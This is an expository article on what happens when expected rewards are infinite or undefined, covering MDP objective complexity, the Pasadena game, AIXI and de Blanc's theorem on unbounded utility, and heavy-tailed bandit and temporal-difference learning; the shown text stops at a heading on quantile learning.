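| What the agent optimises | Rewards never negative | Rewards of both signs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total, surely reaching the goal | polynomial time | polynomial time |
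| Partial or conditional expectation | exponential time | Positivity-hard, but can be approximated |
| Probability that the total passes a limit | exponential time | Positivity-hard |
| Quantile of the total | exponential time | Positivity-hard |
| CVaR of the total | exponential time | Positivity-hard |

Quantiles exist even when the mean is undefined, but optimising one exactly is also Positivity-hard. The difficulty lies in searching over policies. For a fixed memoryless policy, solving a system of linear equations gives the partial and conditional expectations in polynomial time.

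### Conditions on the rewards

Without a goal, one can impose conditions on the rewards. Liu and Koenig list one that is half of the textbook condition on positive and negative rewards. It requires the positive rewards alone to have a finite mean total under every policy, but allows unlimited losses. Weighted norms, which handled wealth as a reward in the coin game, are more restrictive and keep the mean totals of both gains and losses finite.

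Dufour and Genadot, in *On the expected total reward with unbounded returns for Markov decision processes*, wanted to guarantee an optimal policy even when single rewards have no upper or lower limit. This happens in economics, where the reward may be the logarithm of wealth and equal minus infinity at zero. Two of their conditions limit gains:

- *Late gains must vanish.* The mean total reward between steps n and p, if positive, must shrink to zero as n grows, uniformly over all policies and all later steps p.
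- *Large single rewards must be rare.* For each step and every ε > 0, there is a closed set of histories on which the reward is bounded above. The histories outside this set contribute less than ε to the mean of the positive reward, whatever the policy.

They also require some continuity of the rewards and transitions. These conditions restrict losses much less.

The +1 and −1 process satisfies both conditions on gains, because its mean reward is 0 at every step and no reward exceeds 1. The conditions therefore don't exclude an undefined expectation. By convention, Dufour and Genadot set a policy's value to minus infinity if its positive and negative rewards both have infinite mean totals. This makes a policy with an undefined expectation as bad as one that surely loses without limit. The convention is cautious for an agent maximising rewards, but it doesn't treat gains and losses symmetrically.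 Swapping them leaves the process unchanged, yet minus infinity would be the best possible value for an agent minimising costs under the same formula.

### The Pasadena game

The expected return can also be undefined when every run has a finite return. Nover and Hájek's *Vexing expectations* (2004) introduced the standard example, the Pasadena game. A player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the payoff is (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ × 2ⁿ/n dollars, where a negative payoff is a loss. The payoffs for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 2, −2, 8/3 and −4 dollars.

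The chance of needing n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying payoffs by probabilities and adding in the order of the tosses gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … = ln 2, or about 0.693.

But the positive terms alone, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, add up to infinity, and so do the losses 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + …. The expectation is undefined, and the value ln 2 depends on the order of the terms. Taking one gain and then two losses gives

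1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + … = (ln 2)/2, or about 0.347.

Repeatedly taking two gains and then one loss gives 1.5 × ln 2, about 1.04. Other orders can make the sum approach any chosen number: we add gains until the running sum passes that number, add losses until it falls below, and repeat. This process can always continue because the gains and the losses each have unlimited totals, and the overshoot shrinks to zero because the terms do. A series whose sum depends on order like this is conditionally convergent. Non-negative terms avoid the problem because, as Batz and colleagues note, their sum is the least upper bound of all finite partial sums, which doesn't depend on order.

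The order matters in a decision process when prizes arrive at different times. If each payoff arrives on the toss that decides it, the finite-horizon means approach ln 2. If the organiser delays some payments so that each gain is followed by two losses, the means approach (ln 2)/2. The player's total winnings have the same probability distribution in both cases.

### Three ways to compare games without expectations

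Nover and Hájek object that decision theory gives no guidance in cases where it should. For example, the Altadena game pays one dollar more than the Pasadena game on every sequence of tosses, so it is plainly better, but its expectation is also undefined. The philosopher Mark Colyvan replied in 2006 that the choice of whether to play the Pasadena game is ill-posed, and recommended using dominance reasoning alongside expected utility. In response, Hájek and Nover's *Perplexing expectations* (2006) argues that this choice is well posed.

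One option stochastically dominates another if, for every amount x, it is at least as likely to pay x or more, and for some x it is more likely. The Altadena game dominates the Pasadena game in this sense, so dominance settles that comparison. But no sure amount dominates the Pasadena game or is dominated by it, because the game's possible gains and losses are both unbounded. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), which defends stochastic dominance as a general theory of choice, therefore permits a player to take either the game or a sure 100.

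In 2008, Colyvan proposed relative expectation, which subtracts one game's payoff from the other's in each possible state of the world and takes the expectation of the difference. Altadena minus Pasadena is 1 whatever the coin does, so Altadena is better by exactly one dollar. But the two games must depend on the same tosses. If each has its own coin, the positive and negative parts of the difference both have infinite expectation, and the method can't rank the games, although neither game's distribution has changed. For the same reason, it can't show that two separate Pasadena games are equally good. Nor can it determine whether to pay a dollar to play the Pasadena game, since subtracting a constant from the payoff leaves the expectation undefined. In the +1 and −1 process, the method fails before taking an expectation, because subtracting one infinite total from another has no meaning on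 a single run. One would have to compare the totals at each finite horizon.

In *Strong and weak expectations*, Easwaran values a game by its average payoff over many plays. The weak expectation is the number to which this average converges in probability, meaning that for any margin of error, the chance that the average falls outside it shrinks to zero as the number of plays grows. A strong expectation also requires that, with probability 1, the average eventually stays within any such margin.

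The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of ln 2. A standard test for a weak expectation requires that, as x grows, x times the probability of a payoff larger than x in absolute value tends to zero, and the mean computed from payoffs of absolute value at most x approaches a limit. In the Pasadena game, the product is about 1/n at x = 2ⁿ/n, so it tends to zero. Raising x adds the payoffs in the order of the tosses, so the truncated mean approaches ln 2. This is a reason to prefer that order over the others. The Cauchy distribution has no weak expectation because the product approaches 2/π instead of zero.

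| Method | Pasadena against a sure amount | Altadena against Pasadena, same tosses | Altadena against Pasadena, separate tosses | Cauchy gamble against a sure amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking |
| Stochastic dominance | no ranking | Altadena | Altadena | no ranking |
| Relative expectation | no ranking | Altadena, by 1 | no ranking | no ranking |
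| Weak expectation | compares the amount with ln 2 | Altadena, by 1 | Altadena, by 1 | no ranking |

Weak expectations rank the most games, but they are doubtful as a price for one play. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. Even over many plays, the average takes a long time to settle. After a million plays of the original game, there is still about a 38% chance that at least one payoff has by itself shifted the average by more than 0.1.

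The usual axioms of rational choice don't determine the price either. *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover, 2008) discusses Terrence Fine's proof that any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St. Petersburg games are consistent with those axioms. An agent could therefore value Pasadena above Altadena without violating them, even though Pasadena pays a dollar less on every sequence of tosses. Ruling this out requires adding stronger principles, such as dominance.

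One could also require utility to be bounded, which makes every expectation finite, but the values then depend on the bounds. In the Pasadena game, the value approaches ln 2 as the caps rise if gains and losses have the same cap, but it approaches 1.04 if the cap on gains is roughly the square of the cap on losses. This is the same value as when two gains came before each loss.

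## An agent that considers every computable world

The player in the Pasadena game knows the probability of every payoff, but an agent that is unsure what world it is in has to supply the probabilities itself. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, starts by giving some probability to every world that a computer program can simulate. These beliefs are so broad that if the utility function is computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either plus infinity or undefined.

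### How AIXI chooses

AIXI models each world as an environment, a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward after any history. The complexity K of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. AIXI gives each environment a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so every extra bit halves the weight.

Simpler explanations therefore start with more weight. Legg and Hutter give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Most people expect 10 next, but a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and continues with 58. The polynomial needs a longer program, so it gets less weight.

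As observations arrive, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It follows the policy with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all environments. AIXI is a standard theoretical model of a perfect learner, but no computer can run it exactly because no algorithm computes K.

### De Blanc's theorem

The weights add up to at most 1, so a bounded utility always has a finite expectation. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, asked what happens without a bound. In his model, environments are deterministic and utility depends on the agent's endless sequence of perceptions. He makes two assumptions about the prior, which is the agent's starting distribution over environments:

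- Every computable environment has positive probability.
- Some computable function gives a positive lower bound on each environment's probability, based on its program.

Utility is computably unbounded from above if, for any number, a program can find a beginning of a history that guarantees a higher utility, whatever follows. An example is a utility equal to the number of steps before a certain light comes on, or 0 if it never does. The utility is fixed once the light comes on, and it can be arbitrarily large.

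Under these assumptions, the theorem and its corollaries cover every policy:

- If utility is computably unbounded from above, the expected utility is plus infinity or undefined.
- If utility is computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is minus infinity or undefined.
- If both hold, the expected utility is undefined.

Short programs can describe enormous utilities. Suppose a utility of 2ⁿ is possible for every n. The program for an environment that delivers it can consist of a fixed part and a code for n. If the fixed part takes 1,000 bits, a standard code for n = 2,000 adds only 21 more. The environment's weight is then at least 2⁻¹⁰²¹, so it contributes at least 2²⁰⁰⁰/2¹⁰²¹ = 2⁹⁷⁹ to the expected utility. In the St. Petersburg lottery, the probability halves whenever the prize doubles. Here the utility doubles whenever n rises by 1, while the weight falls only about as fast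 as 1/n².

De Blanc's proof also covers priors that fall much faster than this, provided they have a computable lower bound. It therefore needs utilities that outgrow every computable function:

1. *Find a valuable history.* Given a number m, a program can search the histories that begin with what the agent has already seen until it finds one that guarantees a utility of at least m. Checking one history might take forever, so the program checks them all in parallel.

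2. *Describe huge numbers.* Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints, ignoring programs that never halt. For every computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) infinitely often. Otherwise, for some constant c, f(n) + c would exceed B(n) for every n. But by Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own position m in the list and print f(m) + c, so B(m) would be at least f(m) + c.

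3. *Turn the numbers into environments.* For each n, build an environment that computes B(n) and then shows the agent a history with at least that much utility. The environment ignores the agent's actions, so every policy gets this utility.

4. *Compare utility with probability.* The construction in step 3 is mechanical, so the prior's lower bound yields a computable function that exceeds 1/probability for these environments. By step 2, B(n) exceeds this function infinitely often. Each time, utility times probability is at least 1.

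The sum for the mean of the utility's positive part therefore has infinitely many terms of at least 1, so that mean is infinite. More evidence doesn't make it finite, because the agent can always construct such environments to fit everything it has seen, and Bayes' rule never lowers the probability of an environment that was certain to produce the data.

AIXI also considers random environments, and a comment on Paul Christiano's 2022 post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* gives a shorter argument for these. One program can play a St. Petersburg game by drawing a target utility at random and then searching for an outcome that reaches it. The program's mean utility is infinite and AIXI gives it a positive weight, so its contribution to AIXI's expected utility is also infinite.

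### Which assumptions carry the result

A utility can be unbounded and still have a finite mean if no program can recognise large utilities. De Blanc's example is a utility equal to the complexity of the agent's perceptions. The complexity of what the ith program produces grows only like the logarithm of i, so if that program has a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁱ, the mean is finite for any computable policy. The example relies on deterministic environments, because no finite program prints an endless run of fair coin tosses.

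*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) uses an earlier and simpler model, in which an agent chooses one number as input to an unknown function and receives another as output. In this model, a computable utility function has convergent expectations if and only if it is bounded.

De Blanc regards the assumption that utility depends on perceptions as perhaps his most questionable. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than about the family and friends themselves. Without this assumption, the theorem does not apply, but the expectation could still be infinite.

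The remaining option is to change the prior, either by dropping some hypotheses or by giving less weight to those with huge utilities. Commenters on Christiano's post call the second approach a leverage penalty. For a non-negative utility, one could divide each environment's weight by 1 plus the highest utility it offers. Each term in the expected utility is then smaller than the original weight, so the sum is finite. By de Blanc's theorem, any prior that achieves this for a computable unbounded utility must exclude some computable environments or have no computable lower bound. The penalty also makes beliefs depend on desires, since two agents with the same evidence but different utilities would disagree about which world they are in.

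One commenter on the post accepts that a single decision is unlikely to affect an astronomical number of people, but denies that this limits the stakes. If that many people could exist, they could also exist in ordinary situations, each making similar small decisions, and the total stakes would be just as large.

### Bounding the total reward

De Blanc calls a bounded utility perhaps the simplest solution. Legg and Hutter had already built a bound into their measure of machine intelligence. An agent's score is its expected total reward V in each computable environment μ, weighted by complexity:

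Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum covers only environments whose rewards are non-negative and never total more than 1, so every V is at most 1, and so is the score. AIXI is the agent that maximises the score.

Discounting would also have kept the totals finite, but a discount factor sets a horizon. With a factor of 0.95, an agent plans about 20 steps ahead, and whatever the horizon, some task needs a longer one. The choice of horizon can also determine which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per step from the start, while another explores for 80 steps at 0.2 per step and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps, the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900.

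When the total reward is bounded, the designer of each environment chooses a reward schedule, and that schedule, rather than the agent, determines how much later steps count. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent receives 2⁻ᵏ at step k if it has just changed its action, so the rewards add up to at most 1. An environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever violates the bound unless someone rescales its rewards.

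### Hypotheses that stop predicting

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) lets AIXI pursue goals other than reward. The agent's utility can be any non-negative continuous function of the history, so histories that agree for long enough have nearly equal utilities.

In Wyeth and Hutter's model, the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, so every continuous utility function is bounded. If one were unbounded, some first step would have continuations with arbitrarily high utility, as would some second step after it, and so on. These steps form an infinite history with a finite utility. But histories that agree with it up to any chosen length would have arbitrarily high utility, which contradicts continuity. De Blanc's theorem, which concerns unbounded utilities, therefore does not apply, and Wyeth and Hutter prove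 that an optimal policy exists.

A program might predict ten observations and then run forever without predicting the eleventh. AIXI has to include such programs because no algorithm can identify them all. The probabilities they assign to the next observation add up to less than 1, and there are two ways to interpret the missing probability.

On the first interpretation, the missing probability is the chance that the history ends, which many researchers equate with the agent's death. The agent can then take an ordinary expectation, provided it has a utility for each finite history. On the second, the hypothesis leaves what comes next unspecified. It then gives only lower bounds on probabilities, so the agent can't take an ordinary expectation, which requires exact probabilities.

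Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral for this case. For a non-negative utility, it is the area under the graph of the probability that utility is at least b, plotted against b. This area equals the mean if no probability is missing. If some is missing, an unfinished history counts towards "at least b" only if every continuation has a utility of at least b, so it contributes the utility of its worst continuation. For bounded utilities, the integral is the lowest expected utility obtainable by distributing the missing probability over continuations.

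The two interpretations can lead to opposite choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, actions 1 and 2 earn rewards of 1 and 2, and the reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. Each time the agent takes action 2, the history has a 1/2 chance of ending before the reward arrives.

| Policy | Value if the history ends | Value with the worst continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Always take action 1 | 1 | 1 |
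| Always take action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If breaking off means death, action 1 is better. If it means ignorance, action 2 is better, because even the worst continuation earns the minimum reward of 1 per step. When 0 is also a possible reward, the worst continuation earns 0 and the Choquet integral equals AIXI's usual value. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

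### When one step later is always better

Even a bounded utility may have no optimal policy if it is not continuous. In another example from Wyeth and Hutter, the agent earns a reward only the first time it takes action 1. The reward is 1 − 1/t if this happens at step t, with no discounting. Taking action 1 first at step 10 earns 0.9, waiting until step 1,000 earns 0.999, and never taking it earns 0. Delaying action 1 by one more step always increases the reward, so no policy is optimal. The environment still meets Legg and Hutter's condition, because the total reward never exceeds 1.

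This failure is much milder than an infinite expectation. Every policy, randomised or not, has an expected return below 1, so we can compare any two policies, and an agent that is satisfied with 0.999 can act at step 1,000. In the wait-then-stop process, however, a lottery over waiting times can have an infinite expected return. Where de Blanc's theorem applies, expected utility cannot rank any policy above another, so no policy is even nearly optimal.

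### Arguments against unbounded utility in general

De Blanc's theorem concerns one family of priors. Christiano argues in a post that unbounded utilities conflict with basic principles of preference under any prior, even if no numerical utility function represents the preferences.

Suppose there is a baseline outcome and an endless list of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last, with values such as 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. The agent then prefers a half chance of 3 to a sure 1, a half chance of 9 to a sure 3, and so on. Now consider a lottery that pays 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, 9 with probability 1/16, and so on. If each prize, including the 0, is replaced with a half chance of the next one, every replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery should be better. The new lottery pays 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, 3 with probability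 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and so on, and it pays 0 half the time. These are the same probabilities as before, so the lottery would have to be better than itself, which is a contradiction.

The argument uses the dominance principle that improving every part of a mixture improves the whole, even if there are infinitely many parts. If outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, it is enough to assume the weaker principle that a mixture of lotteries that are all worse than some outcome is itself worse than that outcome. Suppose the payoffs are 1, −3, 9, −27, ... with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, and so on. Pairing them from the start makes every pair worse than 0, but setting the first payoff aside and pairing the rest makes every part better than 0.

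Christiano considers bounded utility the easiest solution, but notes that people may not be free to reject their own preferences. He suggests that someone committed to unbounded utility should stop representing uncertainty with probabilities. In a later addition, he is more sympathetic to giving up dominance.

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) show how such preferences can lead to a certain loss. Lin values money linearly and owns a St. Petersburg ticket. A stranger offers her 100 dollars plus a ticket for a separate St. Petersburg game in exchange for hers, and the trip to make the trade costs 50 dollars. She makes the trip, but when she arrives she learns that the stranger's ticket has won 16 dollars. Her own unresolved ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home 50 dollars poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket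 had won, so the trip was certain to lose her money.

Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another given every possible answer to some question, it is at least as good overall, even when the question has infinitely many answers. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting the finite version, such as avoiding sure losses and never paying to avoid information, support the countable version equally well.

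Russell and Isaacs's principle rules out endless lists in which each prospect is at least twice as good as the last. It doesn't quite require bounded utility, though, because it allows one good to be infinitely better than another. For example, an agent may care first about the chance of visiting an aquarium and use the chance of visiting a park only to break ties. Russell and Isaacs show that the preferences satisfying the principle are exactly those that sequences of bounded numbers can represent, with earlier entries taking priority.

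They are not sure they believe the conclusion. They quote the philosopher Vann McGee's objection that, if utility is bounded, a person should give up a thousand years of happiness for a Snickers bar today, provided the happiness would start far enough in the future. They find that preference strange, but they see nothing wrong with someone who would trade a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the life were long enough.

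### What the critics would give up

Some critics keep unbounded utility and change the axioms. *Decision theory unbound* (2024) argues that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory. Savage's axioms, a standard foundation for expected utility, imply that utility is bounded. *Utility need not be bounded* revises them to allow unbounded utilities as well. Other critics reject dominance for infinite mixtures and keep only stochastic dominance. The two lotteries in Christiano's first argument have the same distribution, so stochastic dominance doesn't rank one above the other.

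*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives up the continuity axiom of expected utility theory instead and distinguishes between infinite values. It assigns the St. Petersburg lottery the value log₂ ω, where ω is an infinite number, and a chance p of playing it the value p × log₂ ω. A 50% chance of playing is then worth half as much as playing for certain, whereas valuing the lottery at plus infinity makes the two equal. By Russell and Isaacs's argument, though, no sure outcome could be worth exactly as much as the lottery, because an outcome better than every finite prize would be better than anything the lottery can pay.

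The least radical proposal, from commenters on Christiano's post, is to keep unbounded utility but consider only lotteries with finite means. A mixture of finitely many such lotteries also has a finite mean, but a mixture of infinitely many may not. Christiano replies that our actual uncertainty about the world, for instance about how many happy people there will be, already looks like a St. Petersburg lottery. This suspicion is correct for an agent with AIXI's prior and a computable unbounded utility, because de Blanc's theorem proves that whatever such an agent does, it faces a lottery without a finite mean.

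## Learning when rewards have infinite variance or no mean

A learning agent usually has only a sample of rewards, and the sample average is finite even if the reward distribution has no mean. If the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, the agent can still learn the mean, though more slowly than with finite variance and with a better estimator than the sample average. If the mean doesn't exist, the agent has to learn a different quantity.

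### Averages that never settle

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews how standard statistics fails without a finite mean. The average of independent draws converges to the mean if it is finite and grows without limit if it is plus infinity, by the strong law of large numbers. In the St. Petersburg game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, the average prize over n plays grows roughly like log₂ n, reaching around 20 after a million plays and around 30 after a billion.

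The average of n independent draws from a standard Cauchy distribution has the same distribution as a single draw, however large n is, so it neither grows nor settles as n increases. This can be shown with characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a random variable X is the mean of exp(itX) as a function of the real number t. Every distribution has a characteristic function, which determines the distribution, and the characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions. For a standard Cauchy variable, it is exp(−|t|). In an average of n draws, each draw is divided by n and so contributes a factor of exp(−|t|/n). The product of the n factors is exp(−|t|), the characteristic function of a single draw.

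The Cauchy distribution is a stable distribution, which means that the distribution of a sum of independent draws differs from that of a single draw only in scale and position. Averaging n independent draws from a stable distribution with tail index a ≠ 1 multiplies the spread by n^(1/a − 1).

| Distribution | Effect of averaging n draws on the spread | Factor for 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1/√n | 0.10 |
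| Stable, tail index 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 0.22 |
| Stable, tail index 1.2 | n^(−1/6) | 0.46 |
| Cauchy, tail index 1 | none | 1 |
| Lévy, tail index 0.5 | n | 100 |

The Lévy distribution takes only positive values, and an average of 100 draws from it is distributed like 100 times a single draw.

### When averaging makes large losses more likely

In *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved a similar result for Pareto losses whose tail index is at most 1. A weighted average of independent losses of this kind is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given level above the minimum, as long as at least two of the losses have positive weight.

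If two losses have tail index 1, and each is at least x with probability 1/x, how often does their average reach 10?

- The second loss is at least 19 with probability 1/19. The first is always at least 1, so the average is then at least (1 + 19)/2 = 10.
- Otherwise, the second loss is still at least 1, so the average reaches 10 whenever the first loss is at least 19. This adds 18/19 × 1/19.

The total is 10.2%, compared with 10% for a single loss. This leaves out cases where two medium losses add up to 20, and including them gives the exact figure of 11.5%. The same argument works for every level and all weights, and induction extends it to more losses. The result also holds for tail index 1/2, because a loss with that index is the square of a loss with tail index 1, and an average of squares is at least the square of the average. The same reasoning covers other indices below 1, using other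 powers greater than 1 in place of the square.

This can't happen if the mean is finite, except in the trivial case where all the losses are always equal. Averaging leaves a finite mean unchanged, but a variable that is more likely to exceed every level has a higher mean.

Chen and Wang also describe a stronger version, in which spreading the weights more evenly makes the average even larger. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) reports an extension to independent Pareto losses with different distributions. If the draws are rewards, an average over 1,000 runs of a policy therefore tends to exceed an average over 100 runs. An agent that compares two identical options by their sample averages will usually favour the one it has tried more often.

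### Finding out whether the mean is finite

The sample average is always finite, even when the true mean isn't, so the agent has to look at the tail. The Hill estimator of the tail index uses only the k largest observations. It divides each one by the smallest of the k, averages the logarithms of these ratios and inverts the result. If the four largest losses are 100, 50, 20 and 10, the ratios are 10, 5, 2 and 1. Their logarithms average 1.15, so the estimated index is 1/1.15, or about 0.87, which suggests an infinite mean. In practice, k is often between 1% and 5% of the sample. The method can mislead if the tail isn't close to a power law.

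Chen and Wang collect many estimates of the tail index at or below 1, including 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and nuclear accidents, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. They argue that an infinite-mean model may fit the data best even if every real loss is finite because there is only so much money in the world. Capping the losses makes the mean finite, but the answer may then depend on the cap.

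### Three estimators of a finite mean

Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, studied learning when rewards have a finite mean but possibly infinite variance. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among K options, each of which gives a random reward from its own unknown distribution. Bubeck and colleagues assume that, for some e between 0 and 1, each reward X has a finite moment of order 1 + e, meaning that the mean of |X|^(1+e) is finite. With e = 1 the variance is finite. A Pareto reward with tail index 1.5 satisfies the assumption for every e below 0.5.

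Even when the variance is finite, the sample average can occasionally be far from the mean. Suppose an option gives a reward of 1,000 with probability one in a million and otherwise nothing, so its mean is 0.001. If an agent draws 1,000 rewards at a time, about one sample in a thousand will contain the large reward, and the average of that sample will be at least 1. An agent that makes many comparisons will encounter such samples. Suppose the estimate may miss the mean by more than a guaranteed margin with probability at most δ. With finite variance, as δ shrinks, this margin grows like √(1/δ) for the sample average but only like √log(1/δ) for better estimators. When δ is one in a million, these factors are 1,000 and about 3.7.

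**The truncated mean** replaces every reward whose size exceeds a threshold with 0, then averages as usual. If u is a known bound on the mean of |X|^(1+e), the threshold for the tth reward is

(u × t / log(1/δ))^(1/(1+e)).

A low threshold biases the estimate by removing real rewards, while a high one lets a single large reward dominate it. This choice of threshold balances the two errors and rises with t, so the bias disappears in the long run. With u = 1, δ = 1% and e = 0.5, the threshold for the thousandth reward is about 36. Because truncation is centred on 0, adding the same constant to every option's rewards can change which rewards are removed, and so which option the agent picks.

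**The median of means** splits the sample into k blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. The blocks are large enough that each average exceeds the true mean by more than the margin of error with probability at most 1/4. The median exceeds it by that much only if at least half of the averages do, which has probability at most exp(−k/8). The same bound holds for underestimates. For δ = 1%, the method uses 37 blocks. Computing the estimate requires no bound on the moments, but an agent needs one to calculate the margin of error.

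**Catoni's estimator** reduces the influence of distant rewards on the estimate. The sample average is the number m for which the differences X − m add up to 0. Catoni's estimator is the number m for which the values ψ(s(X − m)) add up to 0, where s is a scale and the function ψ is close to the identity near 0 but can grow as slowly as a logarithm. For example, ψ(x) can be log(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x, with ψ(−x) = −ψ(x). A scaled difference of 1,000 then adds only about 13 to the sum. As the sample grows, s shrinks, so the estimator treats more of the rewards as an ordinary average would. Its guarantee has better constants than that of the median of means but requires a finite variance, so it doesn't cover the case e < 1.

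The rewards 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 300, 2, 3, 1 illustrate the differences, although nine rewards are too few for any of the guarantees to apply.

| Estimator | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Sample average | 35 |
| Truncated mean, threshold 20 throughout | 1.67 |
| Median of means, three blocks in the given order | 2 |
| Catoni's estimator, s = 1 | 3.5 |

The sample average may be right here, because the mean is about 35 if a reward of 300 really occurs once in nine draws. All three robust estimators treat such a reward as rarer until there is enough data to show that it is this common. They still estimate the true mean, unlike a trimmed mean that always removes the same share of a skewed distribution.

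### How much slower learning becomes

Regret is the expected total reward from always choosing the best option minus the expected total the agent gets. Bubeck and colleagues use an optimistic rule, in which the agent adds the margin of error to each option's estimated mean and chooses the option with the highest sum. An option with few trials has a wide margin, so the agent returns to it until it is clearly worse.

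With the truncated mean or the median of means, the worst-case regret after n rounds grows like n^(1/(1+e)), up to a logarithmic factor. No algorithm can achieve a slower rate than n^(1/(1+e)), because for every n there are K options on which any algorithm has a regret of at least 0.01 × K^(e/(1+e)) × n^(1/(1+e)).

| e | Growth of regret | Regret per round after a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms | Increase in rounds needed to halve it |
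|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(1/2) | 0.001 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | n^(2/3) | 0.01 | 8 times |
| 0.1 | n^(10/11) | 0.28 | 2,048 times |
| approaching 0 | approaches n | approaches 1 | no finite increase in the limit |

At e = 1, the rate is the same as for bounded rewards, so finite variance is enough to learn at the usual speed. As e approaches 0, the guarantee becomes useless even though the mean is still finite.

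The options used in the lower bound show why. Suppose two options give the same prize, but the better one gives it twice as often, so their means are 0.2 and 0.1. For e = 1, the prize is 5, and the better option gives it with probability 4%. For e = 0.5, the prize is 25 and the probability is 0.8%. For e = 0.1, the prize is almost 10 million and the probability is about one in 49 million. All these options satisfy the moment condition with u = 1, but in the last case, the agent would usually need tens of millions of trials to see a single prize.

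For a fixed set of options, the regret grows only like log n, even with infinite variance. But log n is multiplied by a factor that grows like (1/Δ)^(1/e), where Δ is the gap between the best option's mean and another's. For a gap of 0.1, that factor is 10 at e = 1, 100 at e = 0.5 and 10 billion at e = 0.1.

### Contextual bandits and decision processes

Many choices, such as which advertisement to show a visitor, depend on context. A linear bandit models this by treating each option's mean reward as a weighted sum of its known features, with unknown weights. In a Markov decision process, the agent must also account for how its actions affect later states.

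*Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the bandit rates to processes with a fixed number of steps per episode, assuming that the loss at each step has a finite moment of order 1 + e. The algorithm ignores losses above a threshold and corrects for the resulting bias. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, its worst-case regret after T episodes grows like T^(1/(1+e)), up to logarithmic factors, even if an adversary changes the loss distributions between episodes. If the distributions stay fixed, the same algorithm's regret grows only like log T. The algorithm does not need to be told in advance which of the two cases applies.

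If the agent must also learn the transitions, the regret has an extra term of order √T, which never grows faster than the first term because e is at most 1. With fixed loss distributions, the bound becomes (log T)². This version also requires the truncated expectation of every loss distribution to be non-negative, though individual losses may be negative.

The algorithm needs to know e and a bound on the moment. Chen and colleagues report that work from 2025 removed this requirement for plain bandits, and other work from that year extended guarantees for both kinds of environment to linear bandits. In all these results, the agent is still learning which choice has the best mean, and the guarantees disappear as e approaches 0.

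### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning estimates the mean discounted return from each state without waiting for a run to end. After the agent moves from state x to state x′ and receives reward r, it updates its estimate V by

V(x) ← V(x) + η(r + γV(x′) − V(x)),

where η is the step size. The target r + γV(x′) combines the observed reward with the current estimate for the next state. The size of an update is proportional to the error, so with η = 0.1 a single reward of 10,000 raises the estimate by about 1,000. Later updates then spread that error to other states.

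Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023), in *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested ordinary temporal difference learning on a random process with 64 states and a discount factor of 0.9. They added Pareto noise with tail index 1.4 to the rewards and subtracted its mean, so every expected return was finite but the rewards had infinite variance. The algorithm represented the values with four features per state, kept its weights within a fixed radius, used a small step size and averaged over the updates. The mean squared error still didn't vanish and sometimes increased, because a noticeable share of runs had extremely large errors. With noise of tail index 1.2, the algorithm also failed on a random process and a circular random walk, each with 256 states.

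Their robust version skips an update if its size exceeds a threshold, and raises the threshold over time. On the same sequences of states and rewards, it converged. As with the truncated mean, the threshold introduces a bias that fades as the threshold rises. For independently sampled states, the bound on the mean squared error falls like T^(−e/(1+e)) after T updates, or roughly like T^(−e) if the features are linearly independent. At tail index 1.4, e can be just below 0.4, so halving the first bound takes about 11 times as many updates.

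The target is still the mean return, and the proof assumes that some weighted sum of the features equals it exactly. If no weighted sum does, an error remains however long the agent learns.

### Learning quantiles instead

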